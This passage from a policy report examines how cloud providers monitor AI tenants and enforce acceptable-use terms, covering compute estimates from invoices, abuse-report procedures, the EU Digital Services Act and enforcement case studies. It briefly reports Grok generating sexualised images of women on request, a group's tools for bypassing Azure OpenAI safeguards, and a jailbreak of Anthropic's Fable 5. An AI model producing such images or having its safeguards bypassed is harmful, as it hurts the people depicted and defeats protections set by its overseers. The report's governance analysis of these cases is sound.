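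Monitoring a hosted model can also reveal something about a training run elsewhere. If the virus laboratory asks Claude on Bedrock to write its training code or sort its data, the prompts may show what the new model is for. AWS could learn more about the run from a few of these conversations than from months of the laboratory's EC2 bills.

### Checks on customised models

When a customer adapts a hosted model, the provider can examine the resulting model as well as the prompts. Microsoft does this automatically when customers fine-tune models through its service. It first checks the training data, then tests the finished model to measure how often its answers are harmful. If the rate is too high for a category such as violence or self-harm, Microsoft doesn't make the model available or charge for the training run. The service records only whether the customer may deploy the model.

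These checks are the closest providers come to testing a tenant's model for safety. They are still far from a test for catastrophic risk, because they measure how harmful the model's answers are and don't assess its dangerous capabilities.

These checks can also stop legitimate work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a job that failed because the training data triggered the check for violence. Ayala's organisation already had permission to change its content filters, and needed the flagged examples to build a classifier. If the classifier was meant to detect violent content, Microsoft's Code of Conduct expressly allowed this training, but the check evidently made no exception for it.

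Amazon monitors some customised models after training. When customers build their own versions of its Nova models and run them on SageMaker, AWS may use classifiers on the inputs and outputs. According to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, the process is fully automated and SageMaker doesn't store the text. If AWS finds a possible violation, it may ask the customer for information, and it may suspend access if the customer doesn't reply.

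### What the provider sees on rented machines

A provider that rents out compute has no prompts to read unless the tenant shares them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what providers do collect, using privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers.

| Information | Do providers have it? | What it can show about a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Yes, though customers can falsify some of it | Who is probably renting the machines |
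| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computing the tenant could have done |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the machines are working together on one task |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | A better estimate of the run's type and size |
| Code, training data and settings | Not normally | What the developer is training, and often why |

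The billing records are more useful than they look, because the amount of computing in a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed and the time they spend working. Suppose a tenant rents 1,024 chips for 60 days, and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. An operation is a single multiplication or addition. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the total is

1,024 × 60 × 86,400 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations.

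The provider knows the first two numbers from its invoices. The speed is an estimate, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. The provider can instead use the chip's maximum speed to get a firm upper limit. If that speed is 10^15 operations a second, the tenant cannot have done more than about 5 × 10^24 operations on these machines. The limit covers everything the tenant did there, so the largest single run may have been much smaller. For example, the tenant may have trained ten models, or trained one for a month and then served it to customers. The limit does not include any computing the tenant rented elsewhere.

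Such a limit can be enough to apply a rule about size. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. At the same useful speed, a tenant would need about 48,000 chips for 60 days to reach that threshold. The provider could therefore tell from an invoice that the run on 1,024 chips was far below it.

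The size of a run isn't enough to determine whether it must be reported. The same order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as genomes. The tenant with 1,024 chips would get the same invoice for training on novels or genomes, but its run would be almost fifty times too small to report if it used novels and about twenty times over the threshold if it used genomes.

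### Recognising a training run

Heim and colleagues argue that providers could also work out what type of task a tenant is running without reading its code or data. In a large training run, thousands of chips stay busy at a fairly constant rate for weeks and exchange data in regular patterns, with little internet traffic. A model answering the public's questions looks different, partly because it has to communicate with its users. The providers they interviewed often already collected this kind of information to improve their services.

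Some experiments support the idea. In a 2022 study that Heim and colleagues discuss, Weiss and colleagues' classifiers distinguished ten AI model designs with 95% accuracy, using records from more than 3,000 AI workloads at MIT. Other researchers reached similar accuracy on different kinds of computing tasks, sometimes using only records of electricity consumption.

It is uncertain how well this would work in a commercial data centre. The researchers ran most of the test workloads themselves, on only a few hardware configurations and probably with more uniform software than real customers use. Some customers might also try to disguise their work. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

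The number of false alarms depends heavily on how many customers the provider checks. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of harmless workloads, a provider that checked 10,000 of them would get about 500 false alarms. But very few customers rent enough chips for a frontier training run. A provider that used its invoices to narrow the list to 40 customers would get at most about two false alarms, and could simply phone the customers involved.

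Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only that a tenant was training a large model, not whether the model was dangerous.

A provider could use confidential computing to find out more without reading the tenant's files. Many AI chips and processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't inspect, and can confirm which program ran there. A developer might use this to prove that it had run a particular safety test, or had not used a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet fully validated these methods in commercial use, and that there had been less research on checking training runs than on checking finished models.

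### Should providers see more?

There are good reasons for keeping providers out of their tenants' machines. A developer's weights, data and training methods are among its most valuable secrets, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google all build competing models. Few developers would rent from a provider whose engineers could browse their files. A tenant's data may also include medical records or private messages from people who never agreed to let a cloud company read them.

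The security argument is probably the strongest, because it applies even to someone who cares only about catastrophic risk. Any system that lets the provider's staff inspect a tenant's weights also gives a spy or a corrupt employee a way to reach them. Heim and colleagues think ordinary cloud security is almost certainly inadequate against hackers working for a government. If a model is dangerous, making it easier to steal could do more harm than leaving it uninspected. For reasons like these, Heim and colleagues reject giving providers direct access to code and data, even though they want providers to have a much larger role in regulation.

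A provider's AUP is very hard to enforce when the provider can see so little of a training run. Most of the clauses that could apply to dangerous training concern its purpose or likely effects, while the provider mostly sees quantities. Fluidstack, for example, bans any use that may endanger another person, but it can't tell from a chip count whether a tenant is obeying. This ignorance can also be convenient, because a provider that doesn't know what a large customer is doing never has to decide whether to lose that customer's business.

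Providers could learn much more without opening any files by registering very large training runs, much as Microsoft registers customers for its restricted services, and comparing each tenant's declaration with the data they already collect. If a tenant said it was rendering films but its machines behaved like a training cluster, the comparison would cast doubt on its claim. It would be much harder to catch a tenant that admitted to training a model but lied about its purpose, and the provider would probably learn the truth only if an employee, a researcher or the police told it.

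## From abuse report to suspended account

A provider that can't see inside its tenants' machines depends on other people to report abuse. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have procedures for taking these reports. If a bank discovers a copy of its login page, built to steal passwords, on a rented cloud machine, what happens to its complaint depends on which company owns the machine.

### Making the complaint

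Anyone, customer or not, may report abuse to AWS. In its *Abuse reporting FAQs*, AWS asks for the exact web address of the page and the reasons for thinking it violates the AUP. If the bank also thinks the page is illegal, it should name the relevant laws. For an attack on the bank's servers, AWS would want the IP addresses and ports on both sides, the times, and log extracts. AWS doesn't tell complainants who the customer is.

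Microsoft's *Abuse Report* page sorts complaints into categories, and the bank would choose "URL - Phishing Website". A report made through the portal can list up to ten addresses, and one sent by software can list any number, according to Microsoft's *What's new in the MSRC Report Abuse Portal and API* (2024). This helps victims of attacks from many machines at once. Google's form asks for an email address, the service involved, the abusive addresses and any logs.

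CoreWeave's AUP gives outsiders no procedure for reporting abuse, but it requires customers to report, with a full explanation, any suspected violation they know about or reasonably should know about. Read literally, this obliges a developer to report itself and other tenants.

AWS has a separate procedure for sexual images of adults shared without their consent. Its AUP does not mention these images, but AWS tells complainants that the policy prohibits creating or distributing them, including those made with AI, presumably because they violate the rights of the person shown. AWS could likewise announce that its AUP covers some kind of dangerous training, as long as one of the six prohibitions plausibly applied.

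### How the tenant finds out

AWS reviews the complaint, works out which tenant was using the address at the time, and emails that tenant. The email includes the complaint and sometimes the complainant's logs, according to AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs*. For customers with Enterprise or Unified Operations support, AWS also alerts the staff who manage their account. If a tenant doesn't answer within 24 hours, AWS may block its machines or suspend its account, though the tenant can ask for more time in exceptional cases.

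Forwarding the complaint makes sense because the tenant is often a victim too. AWS's *Securing compromised EC2 instances implicated in abuse reports* covers machines with vulnerable software, bad settings or an intruder. If someone has broken into a small shop's website to host the fake login page, the shop will probably want to know.

Forwarding an abuse report to the tenant is a much worse idea when the tenant is doing the harm on purpose. If an employee of an AI developer reported a dangerous training run, AWS might send the developer a copy, and the details could reveal who wrote it even without a name. AWS promises people who report sexual images that it won't share their contact details with the tenant without written consent. Its general FAQs contain no such promise for other complaints.

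Google emails the owner of the project, the unit in which customers group their machines and data, and normally gives the owner 24 hours to correct an AUP violation. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* still lists that rule in the version dated 12 October 2026. However, like Crusoe's terms, the terms that Google Cloud published in October 2025 also allow immediate suspension. Section 4.2 permits it for a breach of section 3.3, which prohibits using the services in violation of the AUP.

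Microsoft promises "reasonable notice" unless it believes it has to suspend immediately. Under its click-through agreement, Microsoft gives at least 30 days' notice before suspending a paying customer over an unpaid bill, but sets no minimum for an AUP violation. It may suspend free and trial accounts without notice.

### What the provider may look at

A provider can easily check a complaint about a login page by opening the page. To check a complaint about a training run, it would usually need to see code, data or test results, and contracts differ on whether they allow this.

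Of the big three, Google has the broadest power to investigate on paper. It may investigate any potential AUP violation, which "may include reviewing Customer Applications, Customer Data or Projects". Another section limits its use of customer data to what its data-processing addendum allows, so the power may be narrower than it sounds. AWS also reserves the right to investigate, but its customer agreement lets it access a tenant's content only to maintain or provide the services or to comply with the law. Checking an allegation about a model doesn't obviously fall under either purpose. AWS would probably have to use its right to ask the tenant for information, then judge whether the answer is credible.

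CoreWeave's AUP says it may, but need not, investigate suspected violations "about which CoreWeave has actual knowledge". A detailed complaint could supply that knowledge, but CoreWeave could still ignore it. If it investigates and suspects a crime, it may tell the police, regulators or "other appropriate third parties". That last phrase might let it consult an outside expert, which would be sensible because few hosting companies employ anyone who could judge whether a biology model is dangerous.

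### What the provider cuts off

The table compares the standard terms and published guidance. Negotiated agreements can change all of this, as OpenAI's does at CoreWeave.

| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Usually 24 hours | "Reasonable notice" unless urgent | 24 hours, with broad exceptions | None promised |
| Test for acting | Considers the tenant's ability and willingness to comply | Only as far as reasonably necessary | Uncorrected violation, or another listed ground | CoreWeave's good-faith discretion |
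| What it suspends | Tries to suspend only the offending resources, but may suspend everything | The minimum necessary part of the service | Part or all of the service, often a whole project | Any content, resource or account |
| If the problem continues | May terminate after 30 days' suspension | May terminate and delete data after 60 days | Marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months | May terminate at any time |

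Amazon's test is the most unusual because AWS may consider a tenant's "ability and willingness to comply" when it decides whether there has been a violation, not just when it chooses a penalty. A shop that removes the fake page within an hour might not count as a violator, while a web host that ignores its tenth complaint would. The test works badly for an AI developer that answers every email promptly but is training a dangerous model.

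Microsoft's promise to suspend "only to the extent reasonably necessary" protects tenants better. A suspension under its click-through agreement may last only as long as the reason for it. But Microsoft may terminate a subscription it has suspended more than twice in twelve months, even if the tenant fixed the problem each time.

Google's suspensions can shut down work unrelated to the suspected abuse. According to Google's *Project suspension guidelines*, suspending a project shuts down everything running in it, and suspending a billing account stops every project the account pays for. If Google suspends a user who is a project's only owner, it suspends the project too, so it recommends having more than one owner. A start-up whose founder is the only owner of its project could lose its training cluster over something the founder did in another project.

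Narrow suspensions work well for web pages. The provider can block a fake login page on a shop's website and leave the rest of the site running. In a large training run, suspending one machine usually halts the others until the developer replaces that machine and restarts from a checkpoint. If an intruder used one machine to mine cryptocurrency, suspending only that machine could interrupt the whole run.

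If the training run itself is the problem, suspending only the tenant's GPU machines may not be enough. A provider might leave the storage accessible because the files there aren't running anything, but the tenant could then download its latest checkpoint and continue training elsewhere. To prevent this, the provider would have to lock the storage too, which is a much harsher response to a complaint it may not be able to check.

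### Appeals

AWS customers appeal by replying to the notice, either to explain why the complaint is wrong or to ask AWS to restore their access so they can fix the problem. Ordinary AWS support staff can't help with these cases. In comments below AWS's guidance, one customer complained that the process doesn't help with false reports of spam, and another that months of work had produced only generic answers.

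Google asks for more detail in an appeal, which has to explain what caused the problem, what the tenant has done about it, whether the behaviour was intentional and whether someone had compromised the project. The question about intent suits a tenant that has been hacked, but a developer accused of dangerous training would say that the training was intentional and wasn't dangerous.

Google says it answers most appeals within two business days. *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process*, by the Google community manager ErikaB (2026), acknowledges that customers sometimes wait up to three weeks and warns that sending a second appeal can put them back in the queue. In *No response to an appeal for a suspension of project*, Khaled_m (2025) describes sending many messages during a wait of more than eight days. A developer renting 1,024 chips at $2 an hour each would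 lose about $1 million worth of computing in three weeks.

Microsoft's process can leave suspended customers without help or an explanation. In *My Azure account is disabled*, a Microsoft employee advised a customer to look for an email explaining the violation, then open a support request and work with the security team. Victor (2026), in *Azure Subscription Terminated for Brute Force Activity*, couldn't open a request through the Azure portal because Microsoft had disabled the subscription. Tilada (2025), in *Account Deactivated Without Clear Reason*, had waited over a month for an answer about a student account. Someone on the forum eventually explained that automated monitoring had detected password-guessing traffic from Tilada's machine, which an attacker might have hijacked. They added that Microsoft typically doesn't reinstate student subscriptions.

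People whose appeals go smoothly don't post about it, so these stories can't show how common the problems are. They also come mainly from small customers. A developer with a large contract can phone its account manager. CoreWeave's AUP has no appeal procedure, although its larger customers can presumably phone someone at the company.

### What the Digital Services Act adds

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) turns parts of this process into legal duties for companies that offer hosting to customers in the EU. Since February 2024, they have had to explain clearly in their terms what they restrict and how they enforce it (Article 14), and give everyone an electronic way to report illegal content (Article 16). When they remove a customer's content or suspend the customer because the content is illegal or breaks their terms, they have to give the customer a specific explanation that includes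 the facts they relied on, whether they used automated tools, and how to challenge the decision (Article 17). A student in the EU with Tilada's problem would have a good argument for getting more than a generic message.

The Act defines hosting as storing information that a customer provides, at the customer's request, and its preamble gives cloud computing as an example. A developer that rents GPU machines normally stores its data and checkpoints with the provider, so that part of the service seems to be hosting. It is less clear whether running the developer's calculations counts as storage. If a provider stopped a run because of what the machines were doing, and not because of any file on them, it could argue that Article 17 didn't apply.

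Even where the Act applies, its reporting channel is of little use against dangerous training. It covers only illegal content, and a dataset of published virology papers is usually legal. A notice should also give the content's exact electronic location, such as a web address. And the Act prohibits any general duty on providers to monitor what they store.

Article 18 is the most useful provision for addressing catastrophic risk. If a hosting provider becomes aware of information suggesting that someone has committed or is likely to commit a crime that threatens a person's life or safety, it must promptly inform the authorities. CoreWeave's AUP says only that the company *may* report crimes. So if an employee of a laboratory in Germany sent the laboratory's provider convincing evidence that it was training a model to plan a poisoning, the provider would have to tell the police, whatever its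 contract said about investigating. But Article 18 applies only to suspected crimes, so if the laboratory was merely reckless and no law prohibited what it was doing, the provider could lawfully take no action.

The Act also gives suspended tenants less help than it gives social media users. Online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, generally have to run a free internal appeals system. The preamble excludes from this category cloud services that only provide the infrastructure beneath a website or app, so a company renting out bare machines generally doesn't have to offer such appeals.

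All but small hosting companies must publish yearly figures on the notices they receive, the actions they take and the median time they take to act. These figures could eventually show which clouds deal with phishing fastest. Companies sort the notices by type of illegal content, so the figures wouldn't show how a provider handled a warning about a model that was dangerous but legal.

### Do abuse reports work?

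Researchers have tested abuse reports with experiments, which is rare for any aspect of acceptable-use policies. In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) used websites that the public had reported for distributing malware in autumn 2011. They sent the sites' owners, hosting providers and domain registrars detailed notices about some sites, short notices about others, and none about the rest.

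| Time since notice | Cleaned after a detailed notice | Cleaned with no notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 32% | 13% |
| 16 days | 62% | 45% |

The short notices worked about as well as sending nothing. Detail evidently matters a lot, perhaps because it helps the recipient find the malicious code faster or because a vague complaint looks like spam. But more than a third of the sites were still infected 16 days after even a detailed notice.

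For *Understanding the Role of Sender Reputation in Abuse Reporting and Cleanup*, Çetin and colleagues (2016) sent notices about infected websites from an individual, a university and an established anti-malware organisation. Detailed reports again increased cleanup, but there was no evidence that a better-known sender got better results. I don't expect this to hold for reports about training runs, because the provider can't easily check the claim and has to rely more on who is making it.

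Web hosts detect little abuse without abuse reports. For *The Role of Web Hosting Providers in Detecting Compromised Web Sites* (2013), Canali, Balzarotti and Francillon put their own vulnerable websites on 22 hosting services and attacked those sites repeatedly for nearly a month, using methods that included a fake bank page. The vast majority of the hosts missed even simple signs of an attack, although free tools could have detected most of them.

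All these experiments involved hacked websites, whose owners had good reason to want them clean. A tenant deliberately training a dangerous model has an incentive to continue, so a notice alone would achieve much less.

### Why the process suits a phishing page better than a training run

A fake login page has victims outside the cloud, who can see it and have reason to complain. The provider can match the page's public address to a customer. Anyone who opens the page can tell what is wrong with it, and deleting it solves most of the problem.

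A training run usually has none of these features. Outsiders can't see it, and it may not have any victims yet. An outsider who suspected a laboratory of training a virus-design model might know the laboratory's name but not which cloud it used or the address of any machine. Microsoft's reporting page has a category called "URL - Responsible AI", which covers principles such as safety and accountability, but as its name suggests, it is for things with a web address, such as a harmful chatbot that is already online.

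Some parts of AI development produce ordinary abuse complaints. A crawler that gathers training data can overload other people's websites, whose owners will find the crawler's IP address in their logs. Microsoft has a complaint category for its own search crawler, Bingbot. If an AI agent broke into outside computers during training, the victims could report it in the same way, and the provider might stop the training run without knowing or caring that it involved AI.

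For everything else, the most likely complainant is an employee of the developer, who could name the account and describe the data and test results. The employee would have to fill out a form designed for web addresses and server logs and explain which clause of the AUP the run violated, though on AWS it might not have violated any. Reporting the run might also breach a confidentiality agreement.

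## When providers have acted against AI tenants, and when they have not

Few disputes between a cloud provider and an AI tenant become public. In several public cases, journalists noticed the problem before the provider did. Some providers then cut off part of the tenant's service, while others did nothing that outsiders could see.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that a unit of the Israeli military was using Azure to store files of phone calls it had obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy. Microsoft said its standard terms prohibited this kind of use. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had disabled a set of services to a unit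 within Israel's defence ministry.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) wrote that Microsoft had investigated without accessing the ministry's content. The reviewers looked at the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. They found information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services that supported parts of *The Guardian*'s account. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources included people outside Microsoft with information that the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

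This is the best evidence that a provider can enforce its terms without reading a tenant's data. But the business records would probably have meant little without the newspaper's sources, because a large archive of phone calls produces much the same storage bill as a large archive of films. A provider investigating a training run this way would also need someone to explain what the machines were for, and could then check that explanation against its invoices.

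Smith did not say which clause the unit had broken. The 2026 wording of Microsoft's AUP doesn't mention surveillance, so the company may have relied on the ban on violating other people's rights. For the AI services, it could also have relied on its Code of Conduct. Either way, Microsoft was willing to read a specific prohibition into fairly general terms, and it could do the same for some kinds of dangerous training.

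Microsoft disabled only specified subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft would not say how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to any of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. An anonymous Israeli security official said the decision would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The official had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but with that many subscriptions, the military may well have moved the surveillance to another one. Google and Amazon could not have imposed even this partial suspension under the reported terms of Project Nimbus.

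### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity is an AI search company that answers questions using web pages. In June 2024, WIRED reported that Perplexity appeared to be scraping websites that had prohibited it. Websites usually prohibit scraping with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. Perplexity used AWS servers, so WIRED took its findings to Amazon. According to Fortune (2024), an Amazon spokesperson confirmed on 28 June that the company was assessing the findings and said that its terms prohibit "abusive and illegal activities".

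Robots.txt is not legally binding, but according to The Decoder's *AWS investigates Perplexity AI for potential terms of service violations*, the terms of cloud providers such as Amazon require customers to comply with it. None of the six items in AWS's acceptable-use policy mentions the file. Amazon could still have treated ignoring it as a violation of the website owners' rights, though that would have been debatable.

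Perplexity denied breaking AWS's terms. Its spokesperson said Amazon had looked into WIRED's questions only as part of its standard procedure for abuse reports, according to Gadgetblog's *Amazon reportedly investigating Perplexity AI after accusations it scrapes websites without consent* (2024). She said Perplexity's crawler obeyed robots.txt, but admitted that it ignored the file when a user's question included a specific web address. Perplexity's CEO, Aravind Srinivas, said Perplexity also used other companies' crawlers and that WIRED had identified one of those.

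If Srinivas was right, Perplexity could have benefited from the scraping while its own AWS servers followed the rules. Amazon would then have had to decide whether its terms cover what a tenant pays someone else to do on other machines. It is unclear what Amazon concluded, and there is no mention of a suspension in coverage from that month.

The case is relevant to model training because developers use similar crawlers to collect training data. It should have been fairly easy to investigate, since the websites' owners could check their own logs. Even so, the public learned only that Amazon was looking into it.

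### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

Microsoft went to court over a group it calls Storm-2139, whose members had accessed its hosted models through other people's accounts. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), they collected customers' login credentials that were exposed in public sources. The group's developers made tools to bypass the safeguards on services including Azure OpenAI. The Record described the operation as a deepfake scheme.

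Microsoft first sued in 2024. The court granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website connected to the group. When the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, some members blamed each other, and others published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. On 27 February, Microsoft amended its complaint to name four developers, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It also said it was preparing to refer people to the police in the United States and abroad.

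In the amended complaint, Microsoft (2025) accused the defendants of using stolen credentials and custom software to break into its computers. Its claims included racketeering under federal law, and trespass and interference under Virginia law. It asked for damages and an injunction.

A lawsuit made sense here because suspending accounts would have achieved little. If Microsoft blocked one stolen account, the group could use another, and the block would also shut out the account's owner, a customer whose only mistake was leaving a password exposed.

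The case is a poor precedent for enforcing an AUP against a paying tenant, though. Microsoft's main accusation was that the defendants had no right to use its computers. That argument would work against someone who hijacked rented GPUs to train even a harmless model, but not against a laboratory training a dangerous model on GPUs it had rented properly.

### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among several technology leaders who warned senior US officials about security risks in Anthropic's most advanced models, a source told Reuters (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, The Straits Times, 2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud hosts. Jassy told the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that Amazon's researchers had found,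 according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Tech Times (*Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown*, 2026).

On 12 June, in the same week as Jassy's warning, the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government believed that someone could bypass the safeguard against using Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) attributes the shutdown to the White House. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could hardly have checked every user's nationality overnight.

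Amazon could presumably have stopped selling the models on Bedrock and explained why. Customers could then have gone to another cloud or to Anthropic itself, whereas a government order applied everywhere. If the reports are right, Amazon had a much bigger effect by talking to officials than it could have had through its contract. But the reports rely on unnamed sources, and Amazon did not immediately respond to Reuters. AWS later put Fable 5 back on sale.

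This case comes closest to a provider acting because a model was dangerous. But the models were already finished, and the reported concern was who could use them. The order did affect research, since even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees could no longer work with the models, as Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California pointed out. There is no indication in the reports that Amazon tried to stop Anthropic from training its next model.

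### Account bans in China

Chinese customers of AWS and Microsoft faced a wave of bans on accounts using Claude in September 2026, according to *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」*, a report on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网. One of the accounts was registered in Singapore but was linked to China because of the previous Sunday, an official working day in China to make up for the Mid-Autumn holiday. Presumably the account was busy that day, when most offices in Singapore were closed.

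The bans probably enforced Anthropic's country restrictions, which AWS's terms pass on to tenants. The bans came about two weeks after US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, but the timing may be a coincidence.

The Singapore account shows how much someone can learn from the timing of a customer's requests without reading any of them. Providers could apply the same method to rented compute, where they know when the machines are busy. It would work less well on a training run, because the chips run day and night.

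### Who serves the nudify sites

Nudify sites use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people, mostly women, into fake nudes. Three surveys between July 2025 and March 2026 identified companies that help keep these sites online.

| Survey | Sites examined | Companies serving them |
|---|---|---|
| Lakatos, July 2025 | 85 | Amazon or Cloudflare: 62 |
| Indicator, late 2025 | 10 of the most popular | Cloudflare: 5 |
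| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, March 2026 | 181 | Cloudflare: 104; Vercel: 28 |

Lakatos, an investigative researcher, also found that 53 of the 85 sites let users sign in with a Google account. Indicator, which published that survey, reported that ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4% in six months. The sites covered in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) together averaged about 40 million unique visitors a month.

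AWS already treats such images as a violation of its acceptable-use policy, so at AWS, at least, the terms are not the problem. The sites are also easy to find, since a quarter of visits to the ten largest came from unpaid search results.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue stresses that nothing suggests the infrastructure companies know that nudify sites use their services. Cloudflare and Vercel serve so many customers that they could plausibly be unaware of any particular site. Not knowing that such sites use their services at all is a weaker excuse, at least for Amazon and Cloudflare after Indicator publicly named them. Providers could also start looking for these sites with a search engine.

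The surveys can't measure how often providers remove such sites, because a company could take down fifty in a month and still host a hundred new ones on the day of the count. Operators can move quickly to another host, and many run several sites. Among 28 sites it examined more closely, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found at least 12 clusters that each seemed to share an operator. As with McColo's customers, removing these sites permanently would require several providers to act together.

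The counts are also weak evidence of where the AI runs. Cloudflare mainly delivers a site's pages and shields it from attacks, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue used domain records and similar data to identify the companies providing these services. A site could host its front page on Vercel and generate its images on GPUs rented from another company. Many of these tools build on open models such as Stable Diffusion, which an operator can run and customise on rented machines without going through any provider's content filters.

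App stores did eventually act on the same problem. In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could easily find nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores, but in June it could no longer find them with the same searches. Acting is easier for an app store, which can search its own catalogue, but Apple and Google had also faced repeated public criticism over the apps.

### Grok and its hosts

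The biggest scandal over sexualised AI images involved Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X. Users replied to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress the women or put them in humiliating poses. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance between November 2025 and 1 April 2026, most of them from the end of December to 11 January.

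On 9 January xAI limited the feature to paying users, and on 14 January it added further safeguards. Grok then appears to have stopped complying with these requests, though users posted another 15,000 of them in March. Some of the December images were still on X in late March.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue traces what xAI did but doesn't cover the cloud companies that supply xAI or sell access to Grok. Its account therefore doesn't show whether any of them complained to xAI, threatened to drop Grok or did nothing.

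The cloud providers may have had little power over what happened on X. xAI has very large data centres of its own, and a company can't break the AUP of a cloud it isn't using. Microsoft could have removed Grok from its Foundry platform in protest, but the version on X would have kept running.

### Customers that Amazon turned away

Providers can also refuse a customer before anything goes wrong. In a proxy statement filed on 14 April 2022 (*Form DEF 14A*), Amazon told shareholders that its experts in science, law and policy review potential uses of its AI services that might conflict with the AUP. It also said, "we have turned down customers whose proposed uses would violate our AUP".

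Amazon didn't say how many customers it had refused, who they were or what they wanted to do. It was discussing its machine-learning services and gave the example of Rekognition, which can recognise faces. In 2020, Amazon had stopped police from using Rekognition for facial recognition. It also told shareholders that it had never received a report of the kind of misuse critics alleged.

Amazon's board was arguing against shareholder proposals at the time, so it had a reason to make its checks sound thorough. But a company can get into legal trouble for misleading its shareholders, so Amazon probably did turn some customers away. It would have had to learn what they were planning, either from them or some other way. A developer that just opened an account and rented EC2 machines might never have come to the experts' attention.

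### What prompted providers to act

The table groups the cases by what triggered them. It leaves out nudify hosting and Grok because it is unclear what, if anything, the providers did.

| Trigger | Case | Kind of service | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | Israeli military unit, 2025 | Storage and AI services | Microsoft disabled some subscriptions | 50 days from the article |
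| Press | Perplexity, 2024 | Rented servers | Amazon assessed the claims, with no known suspension | Unknown |
| Break-in, followed by the provider's lawsuit | Storm-2139, 2024–25 | Hosted models | Microsoft seized a website and named four developers | Website seized by early 2025 |
| Government order, reportedly after Amazon's warning | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Hosted models | Anthropic disabled both models | Days |
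| Monitoring, apparently | Claude users in China, 2026 | Hosted models | Accounts banned | Unknown |
| Provider's own review | Amazon's refused customers, by 2022 | AI services | Amazon turned them down | Before the proposed use began |

Nearly all the known actions by providers concerned hosted models or other AI services. Perplexity is the only case mainly about rented machines, and the complaint came from websites that could see the crawler from outside. This is roughly what one would expect, because providers see much more of how hosted models are used. The Israeli case is a partial exception, because providers can see as little of what customers store as of what they run on rented machines, but the review began only after reporting by a newspaper with well-placed sources.

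Parler and WikiLeaks also lost their hosting amid intense public attention. Publicity puts pressure on a provider to act, and it can reveal facts about a customer that the provider has promised not to look for. A provider hosting a secret training run would have neither that pressure nor those facts until somebody leaked the run.

Fifty days seems slow for a case of mass surveillance, but acting quickly has its own risks. In June 2026, *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (Hale, 2026) reported that Railway, a platform that runs other companies' software, blamed a major outage on Google, which it said had suspended its account by mistake. Such an error can also take the customer's own customers offline. A provider should quickly suspend a small account that is attacking hospitals, but take more time when it has only an accusation against a company that thousands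 of others depend on.

### Has a provider ever stopped a dangerous training run?

No provider in these cases stopped or refused a training run because the model itself would be dangerous. It may have happened in other cases, since these are some of the better-known disputes and not the result of a thorough search through court files, company reports and the trade press.

A provider could easily refuse a customer without leaving a public trace. Suppose a GPU cloud's sales staff asked a start-up what it wanted 2,000 chips for, disliked the answer and said they had no capacity. The start-up would have no reason to announce this, and might not know why it was really turned away. The provider would probably keep quiet too, because other customers might wonder what it would ask them.

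This also distorts the comparison of triggers. Cases that begin with a newspaper article are public from the start, but those that begin with an engineer's concern may never become public. Providers may therefore act on their own initiative much more often than the table shows. Failures can also be missing from the table, since a provider that hosted a dangerous run and never noticed would have nothing to report.

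Providers could settle some of this by publishing how many AI customers they refuse or suspend each year, under which clause and for which kind of service, without naming the customers. Some Amazon shareholders have wanted similar information. In 2022 a group of Catholic sisters proposed an independent report on how the company vets its customers, mainly because they worried about governments using its technology for surveillance. According to ICCR, a coalition of investors, the proposal won 40.3% of the vote, short of the majority it needed.

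## Whether the terms cover catastrophic risk

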